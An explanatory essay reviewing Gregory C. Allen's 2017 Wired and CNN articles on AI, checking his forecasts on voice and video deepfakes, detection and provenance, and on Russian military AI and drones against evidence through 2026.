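# Gregory C. Allen's 2017 articles on AI: forged media in Wired, national power on CNN

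## What did Allen write about AI in 2017, and why?

Gregory C. Allen is an American analyst of technology and national security. In mid-2017 he published two short articles on artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. In *AI Will Make Forging Anything Entirely Too Easy* (2017), which the magazine Wired published around the end of June, he warned that new software would soon make audio and video easy to forge. In *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), which CNN published on 5 September, he used remarks by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the businessman Elon Musk to argue that AI would transform military power and that Russia would use it ruthlessly. Both articles share their material with a much longer study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (the Belfer report), which Allen wrote with Taniel Chan and the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center published in July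 2017. More than nine years later, enough has happened to check most of his forecasts.

Allen came to AI from policy and business. He studied political science at Washington University in St. Louis and took a joint degree in public policy and business administration at Harvard. *Gregory C. Allen*, his biography at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, also lists jobs at the rocket company Blue Origin, Samsung, the robot maker iRobot, the consultancy Avascent and the White House science office. In March 2017 Allen was still signing his articles as a Harvard fellow. By 20 July, when CNAS (2017) published an interview with him about the Belfer report, he was its "new adjunct fellow," an outside associate of the center's technology program.

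He later joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had created in 2018 to speed up its use of AI. As director of strategy and policy, he oversaw the department's AI strategy. The Org, a career directory, lists him there from February 2019 to April 2022. That April he moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, and a year later he became the first director of its Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies (CSIS, 2023). He left in April 2026 and now heads his own research firm, Decision Tree Research. The trade show SEMICON Taiwan listed him as a speaker under the firm's name that September.

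### AI in mid-2017

The progress that made AI a subject for people like Allen came mostly from machine learning, which builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a program that tells tanks from trucks in satellite photographs. Its engineers label many thousands of photographs and run them through a large network of simple calculations whose settings start out more or less random. After each batch of guesses, a training procedure adjusts the settings slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. With enough repetition, the program learns to label new photographs well, though no engineer has written down what a tank looks like. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an article Allen co-wrote that September, describes machine learning as "a technology that allows systems to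 learn and improve without explicit programming." This is correct but incomplete, because people still choose the examples and write the training procedure.

Two successes had impressed people outside the field. From 2012 onward, networks of this kind sharply cut the error rate in ImageNet, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and by 2015 the best made fewer mistakes than a trained person who took the same test. The second success was in Go, a board game with too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Chinese player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, a few weeks before the Wired article. Allen and Chan wrote in the Belfer report that the field had moved "much faster than was previously anticipated" over the past five years, and that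 most experts expected the pace to hold or quicken.

All of these programs were narrow AI, built for particular tasks. AlphaGo, for example, could not label a photograph. Few people in government planned for general AI, a system with the range of a human mind. In October 2016 the Obama White House had reported a consensus among industry experts that it was at least decades away. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the network design behind later chatbots, until June 2017, and no program at the time could write a competent page on a subject of the user's choosing. Allen and Chan argued that even without general AI, existing machine learning could automate much of the labor in analyzing satellite images and defending computer networks, and that this alone mattered for national security.

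Governments were meanwhile coming to see AI as a strategic technology that could change the balance of power between states, and this belief shaped their spending and plans. China released its national AI plan on 20 July 2017, the same day as Allen's CNAS interview. According to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, the plan called for the country to catch up by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030. The Pentagon counted AI among the key technologies in its National Defense Strategy of January 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019).

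### The Belfer report

Allen and Chan wrote the study for Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Tom Simonite covered the study for Wired in *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (2017), which gave its length as 132 pages. IARPA had asked how further progress in AI would affect US security and what the government should do about it. Allen and Chan sorted the effects under three headings.

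On military superiority, Allen and Chan claimed that AI will create new capabilities and make existing ones affordable to poorer buyers. For example, a delivery drone that can carry a parcel a long way to an exact address has most of what an attacker needs to carry a bomb there. Only rich militaries had been capable of long-range precision strikes, but commercial drones might give weak states and armed groups a version of that capability. Allen and Chan expected something similar in hacking, where patient, skilled intrusions that once took a large team might one day be sold, largely automated, on the black market.

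Information superiority covers gathering, analyzing and fabricating data. Intelligence services will have more sources than ever for working out the truth, but Allen and Chan thought it would become "much easier to lie persuasively." Their example is forged audio and video, which is where the Belfer report and the Wired article overlap.

The economic part is the most speculative of the three. Allen and Chan thought AI might bring a new industrial revolution, and they repeated a prediction by Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, that a third of American men between 25 and 54 might be out of work by the middle of the century. They compared heavily automated countries to oil states that suffer from the "resource curse," in which a government funded by oil has little reason to serve its citizens. They also expected population to matter less to national power, so that a small country with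 a real advantage in AI could be far more powerful than its size suggests.

These expectations are in tension, because a country gains little from inventing a drone if a militia can buy it, but leading in AI matters a great deal if even a small state can turn an edge into power. Allen and Chan dealt with this tension by treating the spread of a technology as something that governments can partly steer. They noted that the United States gave up biological weapons as these became cheaper and simpler to make, and invested heavily in stealth aircraft, where a lead proved durable. They wanted officials to ask whether each military use of AI would stay expensive and difficult, and whether it would favor the attacker or the defender.

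The bioweapons and stealth examples come from the historical part of the study, in which Allen and Chan looked at how the United States had handled nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Another case is the Rolls-Royce Nene, a jet engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it for the MiG-15, a fighter which was used to kill Allied airmen in Korea. Allen and Chan concluded that a government has to restrain some sales by the same industry it is trying to promote, because so much technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications.

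The method has a weakness, because all four cases are technologies that turned out to matter for military power. They can suggest how governments behave once a technology matters in this way, but they help much less in deciding whether AI will. Allen and Chan argued that AI's effect would be at least as great. Two years later, the Congressional Research Service surveyed the debate and found that most analysts expected an effect somewhere between evolutionary and revolutionary, while a small number expected very little. The Belfer report's forecast was therefore among the bolder ones.

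Allen and Chan's eleven recommendations are more cautious than their forecasts. The recommendations aim to preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful uses of AI and manage catastrophic risks. Allen and Chan asked for war games, more money for basic research, dedicated AI-safety organizations in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and a study of which applications the United States should try to restrict by treaty. They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency to look for technical defenses against AI-enabled forgery. Little of this would fit in a newspaper column, so a reader who knows only the Wired and CNN articles could think Allen was more alarmist than he was.

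### Five pieces for general readers

Allen published five popular pieces in 2017, of which the Wired and CNN articles were the second and third.

- 27 March, Vox: in *America's plan for stopping cyberattacks is dangerously weak* (2017), Allen called for stronger American diplomacy, deterrence and defense in cyberspace.
- 30 June or 1 July, Wired: in the article on forgery, he warned that people would soon lose the habit of trusting what they see and hear on a recording. The Belfer report has the earlier date and CNAS the later.
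- 5 September, CNN: he argued that Putin was right about the importance of AI, and Musk about the danger of competing for it.
- 8 September, Foreign Policy: with Elsa B. Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, he argued that Beijing was following a course that the Obama administration had laid out in three reports in late 2016.
- 4 December, the blog of the Council on Foreign Relations: in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), he urged Washington to answer China's plan with money and a strategy of its own.

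The Vox article contains little about AI beyond a hope that it would soon find and fix many security holes before a system goes into use. But two of the article's ideas return in the later work, and the first concerns theft. When Chinese spies stole the plans for the F-35 fighter, Allen wrote, they saved their country years of development but did not get a working aircraft, because building one is extremely hard. But someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself and can copy it at almost no cost. The Belfer report raises the same concern about capabilities that spread cheaply.

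The other idea is drawn from the Hague conference of 1899, where the leading powers agreed to ban attacks from the air for five years. Allen opened the Vox article with this example, used it again with Chan in the Belfer report, and told Simonite in July that "some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible." The Vox article says the ban "evaporated" when war broke out in 1914. Simonite's version is more accurate, since the powers had let the ban expire after five years. This weakens the example a little, because letting an agreement lapse in peacetime is weaker evidence that a weapon is irresistible than breaking one to survive a war. The weapon in 1899 was also only a balloon, since the Wright brothers did not fly until four years later. Allen and Chan nonetheless concluded that preventing wider military use of AI was "likely impossible," and that governments should aim to manage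 it safely instead.

The Wired article came first, and Allen and Chan quote it in the chapter on information superiority in their Belfer report. In the CNN article, Allen cites that report for his central comparison, of AI with aircraft and nuclear weapons. He says the report is his own, though a hurried reader might still take the Harvard report as independent support. The CNN article also words the claim slightly more strongly. The report's executive summary refers to AI's "potential" to rank with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology, while the CNN article calls a revolution in military technology "likely" and leaves out computers and biotechnology.

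By December his attention had moved from Russia to China. Allen's post for the Council opens with a warning from Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, that the United States could no longer take its technological supremacy for granted. Allen pointed to Chinese programmers who routinely won international machine learning contests, and to the search company Baidu, which by his account had software that recognized speech better than people a year before any Western firm did. He called AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol China's "Sputnik moment," after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into the space race, because Chinese leaders learned from the match that AI was critical and that they were behind. He wrote that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2025, but the target was 2030. He predicted that China would likely dominate AI unless American policy changed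 on a massive scale, and noted that the Trump administration's latest budget would cut the National Science Foundation's spending on AI by a tenth.

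## What did the Wired article predict about forged audio and video, and what came true?

Allen opened the Wired article with James Comey, whom President Trump had fired as FBI director in May 2017. On 8 June, Comey told a Senate committee that he hoped there were tapes of his conversations with the president. Allen saw this remark as an example of how people normally use recordings to settle conflicting accounts. In the opening paragraphs, which CNAS reposted, he wrote that anyone who saw a clear and apparently unedited video of a politician taking a bribe could still assume that it had happened, but he thought AI would soon end this.

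For decades, anyone with a cheap device could record a conversation, but a convincing fake took skilled people, equipment and money. Recordings were good evidence because so few people could afford to forge them. Allen and Chan argued in the Belfer report that AI would reverse this, making fakes easier to produce than real recordings. A fake recording of a politician's wrongdoing might soon take an afternoon to make, while capturing real wrongdoing can take months of surveillance.

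In mid-2017 the evidence for this was a handful of demonstrations. Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, could copy a voice from one minute of audio, though the copies still sounded metallic. Face2Face, a system from Stanford and two German institutes, transferred an actor's expressions to another person's face on video in real time. Less than two weeks after the article appeared, researchers at the University of Washington presented software that matched a speaker's mouth movements to an audio clip, but it needed about 14 hours of footage of that speaker.

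Allen made two dated forecasts in a passage that the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog in *The Future of Forgeries* (2017). Realistic audio forgeries might fool the untrained ear in "as little as two or three years" (2019 or 2020). In five or ten years (2022 to 2027), forgeries might fool at least some types of forensic analysis, in which experts or software check whether a recording is authentic.

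### How a forger trains against a detector

The technique that most worried people in 2017 was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. *Don't Believe Your Eyes (or Ears)* explains that a GAN consists of two competing neural networks, one that produces forgeries and one that tries to detect them. A GAN that forges photographs of faces, for example, is trained as follows.

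1. The forger turns a list of random numbers into an image. At first the result is meaningless noise.
2. The detector receives a mixture of real photographs and forgeries, and gives each one a probability of being real.
3. The training procedure adjusts the detector's settings so that it scores the real photographs higher and the forgeries lower.
4. The procedure then holds the detector fixed and adjusts the forger. Because the detector is itself a chain of calculations, the procedure can work backward through it to find which changes to the image would have raised the score.
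5. The two networks repeat this many thousands of times.

Suppose a detector sees equal numbers of real photographs and forgeries, and a certain kind of image appears with frequency r among the real photographs and f among the forgeries. The best possible detector gives such an image a probability of r / (r + f) of being real. If the image is three times as common among real photographs, the probability is 75%. If the forger matches the real frequencies exactly, which rarely happens in real training, the probability is always 50% and even the best possible detector can only guess.

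Most of the best forgeries in 2026 come from methods other than GANs. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it step by step, and some voice systems predict the next fragment of sound the way a chatbot predicts the next word. GAN training is now used mostly as one component of larger systems. The forecast depended only on some method continuing to improve, not on GANs in particular.

### Could audio fool the untrained ear by 2020?

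*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reports that in 2019 criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and persuaded the company's British subsidiary to transfer $243,000. A single case doesn't settle whether the prediction came true, and this victim was expecting to hear that voice over a telephone line, which hides many flaws.

A listening test from 2021 is better evidence, because its forgeries came from 13 systems in a 2019 research contest. The 472 participants caught 72.9% of the fakes. Allen's forecast was on schedule if "fool" means to fool people some of the time, but his date was about four years too early if it means that listeners cannot tell the difference.

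Lavan, Irvine and colleagues tested this stricter meaning in October 2024 for their paper *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). They used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each, then played the clones and the real voices to 50 British listeners. The listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had edited the breaths and background noise out of both sets, which may have removed useful clues. Another 50 listeners were much better at recognizing voices that ElevenLabs had invented instead of copied, and called only 41% of those human.

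Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) used more natural recordings of 220 American speakers. The study's 300 listeners did somewhat better than chance, especially on longer clips. Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) repeated the 2021 test as an online game with forgeries from 138 systems.

| Listening test | Listeners | Fakes identified | Real voices identified |
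|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 test, forgeries from a 2019 contest | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |

The last row looks reassuring only because it averages old systems with new ones. Players caught 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which a criminal would be likely to use. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who judged scam calls scored 37.5%, worse than a coin toss, but there were only 22 of them and each heard 16 clips.

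Unlike most fraud victims, these listeners all knew that some of the voices were artificial. Barrington and colleagues therefore ran a second test without mentioning AI, in which 304 people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener said yes 83% of the time when one clip was a clone of the other speaker's voice, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. *VIPBench* (2026), which recruited 1,290 listeners, found a lower rate of 59% for clones and their originals. Even at that rate, a stranger with a short sample of someone's voice has a good chance of passing for that person.

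Allen gave no date for video, but he predicted tools that would beat the computer graphics of 2017 and that untrained amateurs could use. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues used seven current video generators, four of them commercial products that anyone can pay to use, to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public. People identified 52.6% of these clips as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two collections built largely from older kinds of face manipulation. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, which makes fakes harder to detect. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers caught 43% of the videos that AI had made from a written description but 79% of those it had made by animating a still image, so detection still depends heavily on how a video was made.

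### Can forgeries fool forensic analysis?

Schneier replied to the article that he was not worried about the untrained ear and was more worried about forensic analysis. This makes sense for a disputed recording that somebody has time to examine, because a court or a newspaper can call in an expert. It makes less sense for most of the known frauds, which are telephone calls where the victim has to decide within minutes. A reader called Josh objected under the post that a news outlet might retract a fake after most of its audience had already absorbed it.

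Automated detectors do very well on forgeries that resemble the ones they trained on. Researchers usually measure this with the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives 50%. The detector in *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reached 1.454% across 14 standard collections of speech.

The results are much worse when the forgeries are new to the detector. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on 53,628 English and Spanish samples. The forgeries came from ten recent voice systems. The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and four were at 47% or above. Shykula and colleagues found the same for video. They scored nine detectors by how often each ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. One detector's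 score fell from 94.3% on an older collection to 49.8% on the new one, where the best detector scored 69.7%.

These forgeries were made in laboratories, but *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected material that journalists and other users had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 89% of the audio, 82% of the images and 78% of the video. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips.

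Chandra and colleagues estimated that human forensic analysts are at least 90% accurate. They based this on how often their own labelers agreed, which can overstate accuracy because two analysts can make the same mistake. The labelers also excluded any item they could not decide on. They did much of their work by tracing clips to their sources, which greater realism in a clip cannot prevent.

Allen's second forecast had therefore come true by 2024, well within the period he gave. It was easy to meet because forgeries had to fool only "some types" of analysis. None of these tests shows that a forgery can regularly fool a skilled analyst who has the original file and time to investigate where it came from.

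### Does the forger or the detector have the advantage?

Schneier expected an arms race that the forgers would win. One reader, who signed as gwern, gave a reason he might be right. A GAN already contains a detector, so anyone who invents a better automated test for forgeries also gives forgers a better training signal, because they can put the test into the training loop. Another reader, cine, gave a reason he might be wrong, replying that a forgery has to be perfect while a detector needs to find only one mistake. In most of computer security the defender must avoid every error, so on this view forgery is a rare case where the defender has the easier job.

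Gwern's argument holds only if the forger has access to the detector, or can at least query it many times. A laboratory can keep its best test private, but then the test protects few people. Research contests now openly encourage forgers to compete against detectors. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a contest that year that asked teams to forge 480 utterances by 16 speakers and multiplied the score for quality by the score for evading the detectors.

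Cine's argument assumes that the mistake is still in the file when it reaches the detector. Another reader, Joshua Bowman, pointed out that a forger can lower the quality on purpose, pass the result off as phone footage, and let YouTube's compression destroy whatever clues remain. Sharma and Wang's results support his point. Ordinary MP3 compression raised their best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, close to guessing. Oddly, adding white noise helped the same detector.

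A detector also has to avoid flagging genuine recordings, which is very hard when forgeries are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 recordings are fake and that a detector matches the 1.454% error rate in *Teffic-Audio*. It catches 98 or 99 of the fakes but also flags about 1,450 genuine recordings, so only about one alarm in sixteen is correct. An operator can set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more fakes. Cine is probably right about a single important recording with a good original, and gwern is probably right about the many compressed clips that people actually see.

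### Has the meaning of evidence changed?

Allen expected cheap forgery to "transform the meaning of evidence and truth" in journalism, government, criminal trials and national security. The first widespread abuse, however, was pornographic. *Weaponised deep fakes* (2020), a brief from the Australian think tank ASPI, dates some of the first public deepfakes to November 2017, when Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces into pornography. Allen had used a celebrity sex tape as an example, but his concern was whether the tape was real. Sexual deepfakes hurt their victims even when every viewer knows they are fake. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 reflects this by making it a crime to publish such images without consent and giving platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

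Fraud fits Allen's argument much better. CNN reported in February 2024 that a finance worker had paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer. Judging only by the best-known incidents, the sums have grown a hundredfold since the British case of 2019.

The effect on elections is harder to find. In January 2024 thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake Biden voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The forgery was cheap. Barrington and colleagues note that its maker earned $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Biden won the primary anyway. Regulators fined Steven Kramer, the consultant behind the call, $6 million and declared AI voices in unsolicited robocalls illegal, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

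Courts have changed less than Allen feared, partly because American judges already required the side offering a recording to produce some evidence that it is what they say it is. In 2025 a California judge threw out a housing case after the plaintiffs submitted a deepfake of a witness. The same year, the federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence drafted a special rule for suspected deepfakes but held it in reserve until the problem became more common.

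Easy forgery also helps liars dismiss real evidence as fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected the argument. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans between 2020 and 2022. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support among people who had read about the scandal, but mostly not among people who had seen it on video. At that time, at least, video still had much of the authority that Allen expected it to lose.

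Müller and Choong think that this authority is now weakening. Between their two tests, listeners' accuracy barely changed on fake speech but fell by 8.6 percentage points on real speech. They conclude that listeners hear flaws as well as before but trust genuine recordings less. That is only partly right, because listeners who had simply become more suspicious would have caught more of the fakes, and these listeners caught slightly fewer. They also got worse at telling real from fake. Some of the drop may be due to the recordings, since some of the real clips came from newer collections. Even so, people who were listening for fakes misjudged more than a third of the genuine clips.

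### Registering a recording when it is made

In Recommendation 11 of the Belfer report, Allen and Chan wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) to explore defenses including a camera that registers a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's contents. The common function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes the hash to one that begins 185f8db3.

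Suppose a bystander films an arrest at two in the afternoon, and the camera immediately sends the video's hash to a public register. A year later, a defense lawyer calculates the file's hash and gets the same 64 characters. This shows that the file existed that afternoon and that nobody has altered it since, because no known method can produce a different video with the same hash. It does not show that the arrest happened, because the bystander could have staged the scene or filmed a screen playing a forgery. A mismatch shows even less, because an app that compresses the video produces a copy that looks the same but has a completely different hash.

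The main standard in 2026 uses more than a hash. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes the specification behind Content Credentials, which are cryptographically protected records of where a file came from and how people changed it. The camera signs the hash with a secret key, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change, so a newspaper can crop a picture without invalidating its record. Leica sold the first camera with this feature in 2023, and Google built it into its Pixel 10 phones in 2025.

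The signature is only as reliable as the device that creates it. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not captured. Many websites also strip the record from uploaded files, and most genuine recordings never had one.

NIST and the NSA eventually did roughly what Allen and Chan had asked, by issuing guidance more than seven years after their report. In November 2024, NIST reviewed provenance records, watermarks and detectors and found that no single technique was enough. In January 2025, the NSA and its partners in Australia, Canada and Britain recommended Content Credentials, especially in combination with watermarks that remain if the provenance record is lost.

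Legislators have concentrated on the generators. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-made content since September 2025. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make synthetic output identifiable through machine-readable marks, and its transparency duties phase in from August 2026. California passed a similar requirement for large AI providers. Its law comes closest to Recommendation 11, because from 2028 makers of new cameras and phones must give buyers the option to embed provenance data. But label laws work only on companies that obey them. Three of the seven generators that Shykula and colleagues tested are open models, which a forger can run privately without any label. These models take between 3 and 33 minutes to make a five-second clip on one high-end chip.

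## What did the CNN article say about Russia, and was it right?

The CNN article starts from a televised "open lesson" that Putin held for more than a million pupils across Russia. He gave it in the Yaroslavl region on 1 September 2017, the first day of the school year. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), do not mention AI. He told the pupils that some competitors had larger populations and "more advanced technology," and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty.

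Putin turned to AI later, while talking with students. Allen quotes him as saying that AI is the future "of all of mankind" and that whoever leads in it "will become the ruler of the world." According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he also thought it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. The news site GantNews reported that he promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share the technology with the world as it already shared nuclear technology. Russia sells its reactors, however, and the buyers often depend on Russian loans and fuel for years. According to AAP's *Putin* (2017), he also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been beaten would have to surrender.

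Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war* observed that Putin's calmer remarks were "lost in the din." Allen left them out too, although they would have supported his view that Russia was behind. Putin warned against monopolies and told children that other countries had better technology, so he probably thought Russia was behind too.

Musk joined in on 4 September, tweeting that competition between states for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo," as Gajanan reported in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (2017). Futurism's *AI Goes to War* reproduces a second tweet, in which Musk suggested that an AI might start the war itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win. Allen quotes only the first tweet, and his article is entirely about people using AI against other people.

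### A headline that claims more than the text

The headline says that Putin and Musk are right and that whoever masters AI "will run the world." The article itself claims much less. Allen agrees with Musk only that countries are pursuing AI superiority and that "this pursuit brings new risks." He doesn't predict a world war, and he expects Russia to fall short. Editors usually write headlines, so the exaggeration may not be his.

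Allen argues that AI will probably change warfare as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons did. He thinks Russia is unlikely to make the breakthroughs, because the American and Chinese technology industries are larger, more sophisticated and growing faster. But Russia never led in internet technology either, he points out, and it still built a formidable force of hackers. He expects it to exploit AI in the same way, helped by its willingness to break international laws and norms.

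Allen's argument relies heavily on the analogy to hacking, and he makes its examples sound somewhat bigger than they were. He says that Russian hackers knocked out "a substantial portion" of Ukraine's power grid, but the best-known attack, in December 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers for a few hours. The analogy is also imperfect because an army that wants to fight with drones needs factories, chips and motors in enormous quantities, while a small team can break into a foreign network with ordinary computers.

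### The 30% plan

Allen writes that Russia has approved a plan for remote-controlled and AI-controlled robots to make up 30% of its combat power by 2030, but his source gives a date of about 2025. That source is a Defense Update article that puts the goal "ten years from now," and the notes to the Belfer report date it to 31 December 2015. TechNewsWorld's *Putin*, which covered Allen's article at the time, also gives 2025. So does a Russian army journal of August 2017 that Thomas cites in *Russian Robotics* (2021), although its figure is for robots as a share of the army's weapons and equipment. In 2014 the Russian defense ministry approved a robotics program with 2025 in its name, according to Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014).

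The later date may come from a mix-up between Russian and American forces. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2016 Russian paper's prediction that robots will make up 30% of combat vehicles in the American armed forces by 2030. Nothing proves that Allen or anyone he read made this mistake.

Allen also changed the kind of machines in the plan. Defense Update described "remotely-controlled and robotic platforms," and Allen called the robotic ones "AI-controlled." Most of the machines in the Defense Update article are ground vehicles such as the Uran-9, a small tracked robot with a cannon and anti-tank missiles that works with a manned control vehicle. Five years later, Allen himself warned that Russian arms makers routinely describe robots as AI when they use no machine learning.

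Russia probably missed the target for ground robots. Its forces received only "several hundred" in 2024, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). Whether it met the target for combat power as a whole depends on the measure used, because flying drones have spread much faster. Russia's ambition has still grown. Vadym Skibitskyi, a Ukrainian intelligence official, said in 2025 that Russia wanted unmanned systems to eventually reach 40% on the battlefield, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's intelligence reveals Russia's plans for missile and fighter jet output* (2025).

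### What American policy actually says

Allen contrasts Russia with the United States, where he says the Pentagon had just renewed a policy that forbids autonomous weapons from deciding to use lethal force. He is wrong about the policy, which is looser than that. The Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in May 2017 and in force when he wrote, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander could satisfy that by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

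Allen himself wrote the best rebuttal. In 2022, after three years at the Pentagon's AI center, he published a commentary on the directive, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, through his new employer, CSIS. He wrote that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human "in the loop," and that a colonel who believed otherwise was "simply wrong." He did not mention that his own CNN article had made much the same claim.

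As Allen explains there, the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets a person has chosen, and an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, who check them against legal and safety standards and eleven additional requirements. Others, including cyberweapons, are exempt.

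Others had read the directive the same way. Human Rights Watch had called it a moratorium, as Lawfare points out, and someone who worked on the 2023 revision describes the supposed ban as a "myth" in War on the Rocks. That revision kept the Department of Defense's phrase about human judgment. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still noted that, "contrary to a number of news reports," American policy does not prohibit these weapons.

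Allen's broader point about American restraint has some support. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023), and Allen wrote in 2022 that nobody had even tried to get one through it. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this demanding review when the military need is urgent, so the contrast with Russia is smaller than it would be if the United States had a legal ban. Allen was right to be doubtful about Russia. In December 2024, it was one of only three countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported.

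### Russia's place in AI

The forecast that Russia would not lead in developing AI has held up very well. In *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), the US Army's Transformation and Training Command describes a sector held back by sanctions, capital flight and the departure of IT workers. Russia's digital minister told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, had left the country that year. Chips are an even harder problem, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and no Russian factory could replace it.

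An American army command has reasons to describe a rival as weak, but Putin has said similar things. In November 2024 he told the Valdai Club, an annual gathering of foreign-policy experts, that most AI platforms were foreign and that Russia had to develop its own "sovereign AI," according to the Russian university HSE. His words reached classrooms, as they had in 2017. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the education ministry changed the curriculum mid-term so that pupils could study them.

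Russia does have large language models, including GigaChat from the state-owned bank Sberbank and Alice AI from the search company Yandex. Putin hopes to power more computing with nuclear energy, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*, but more electricity will not make up for missing chips. In 2024 he told Sberbank to work more closely with Chinese researchers. His claims about AI have also become more modest. He once spoke of ruling the world, but in April 2025 he said that whoever masters military AI first "will have greater advantages on the battlefield."

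### Drones and autonomy in Ukraine

Allen's forecast that Russia might lead in weaponizing AI was bold when he wrote it. A month later, the analyst Samuel Bendett said that Russia was still behind China, Iran and Turkey in armed unmanned systems, though ahead of the United States in electronic warfare (Freedberg, 2017). The war in Ukraine has since changed this picture. China Daily (2025) quoted the Russian defense minister, Andrei Belousov, as linking "up to 80 percent" of fire missions to unmanned systems, a figure that CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* repeats. Ukraine's commander-in-chief attributes up to 70% of the war's equipment losses to drones, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026). Both figures are upper limits given by men who want more drones, but the two men are on opposing sides and their estimates are roughly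 similar.

These figures measure drones, and most drones in the war need very little AI. A pilot watches video from the drone and steers it into the target. AI is most useful when jamming breaks the radio link, often in the last few hundred meters. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then looks for that vehicle in each video frame and steers to keep it centered. Because a person chose the target, this drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition.

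Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. If so, the V2U is an autonomous weapon, close to the machine Allen described that can "fight and kill" without an operator. Its computer combined a Chinese circuit board with a module from the American company Nvidia.

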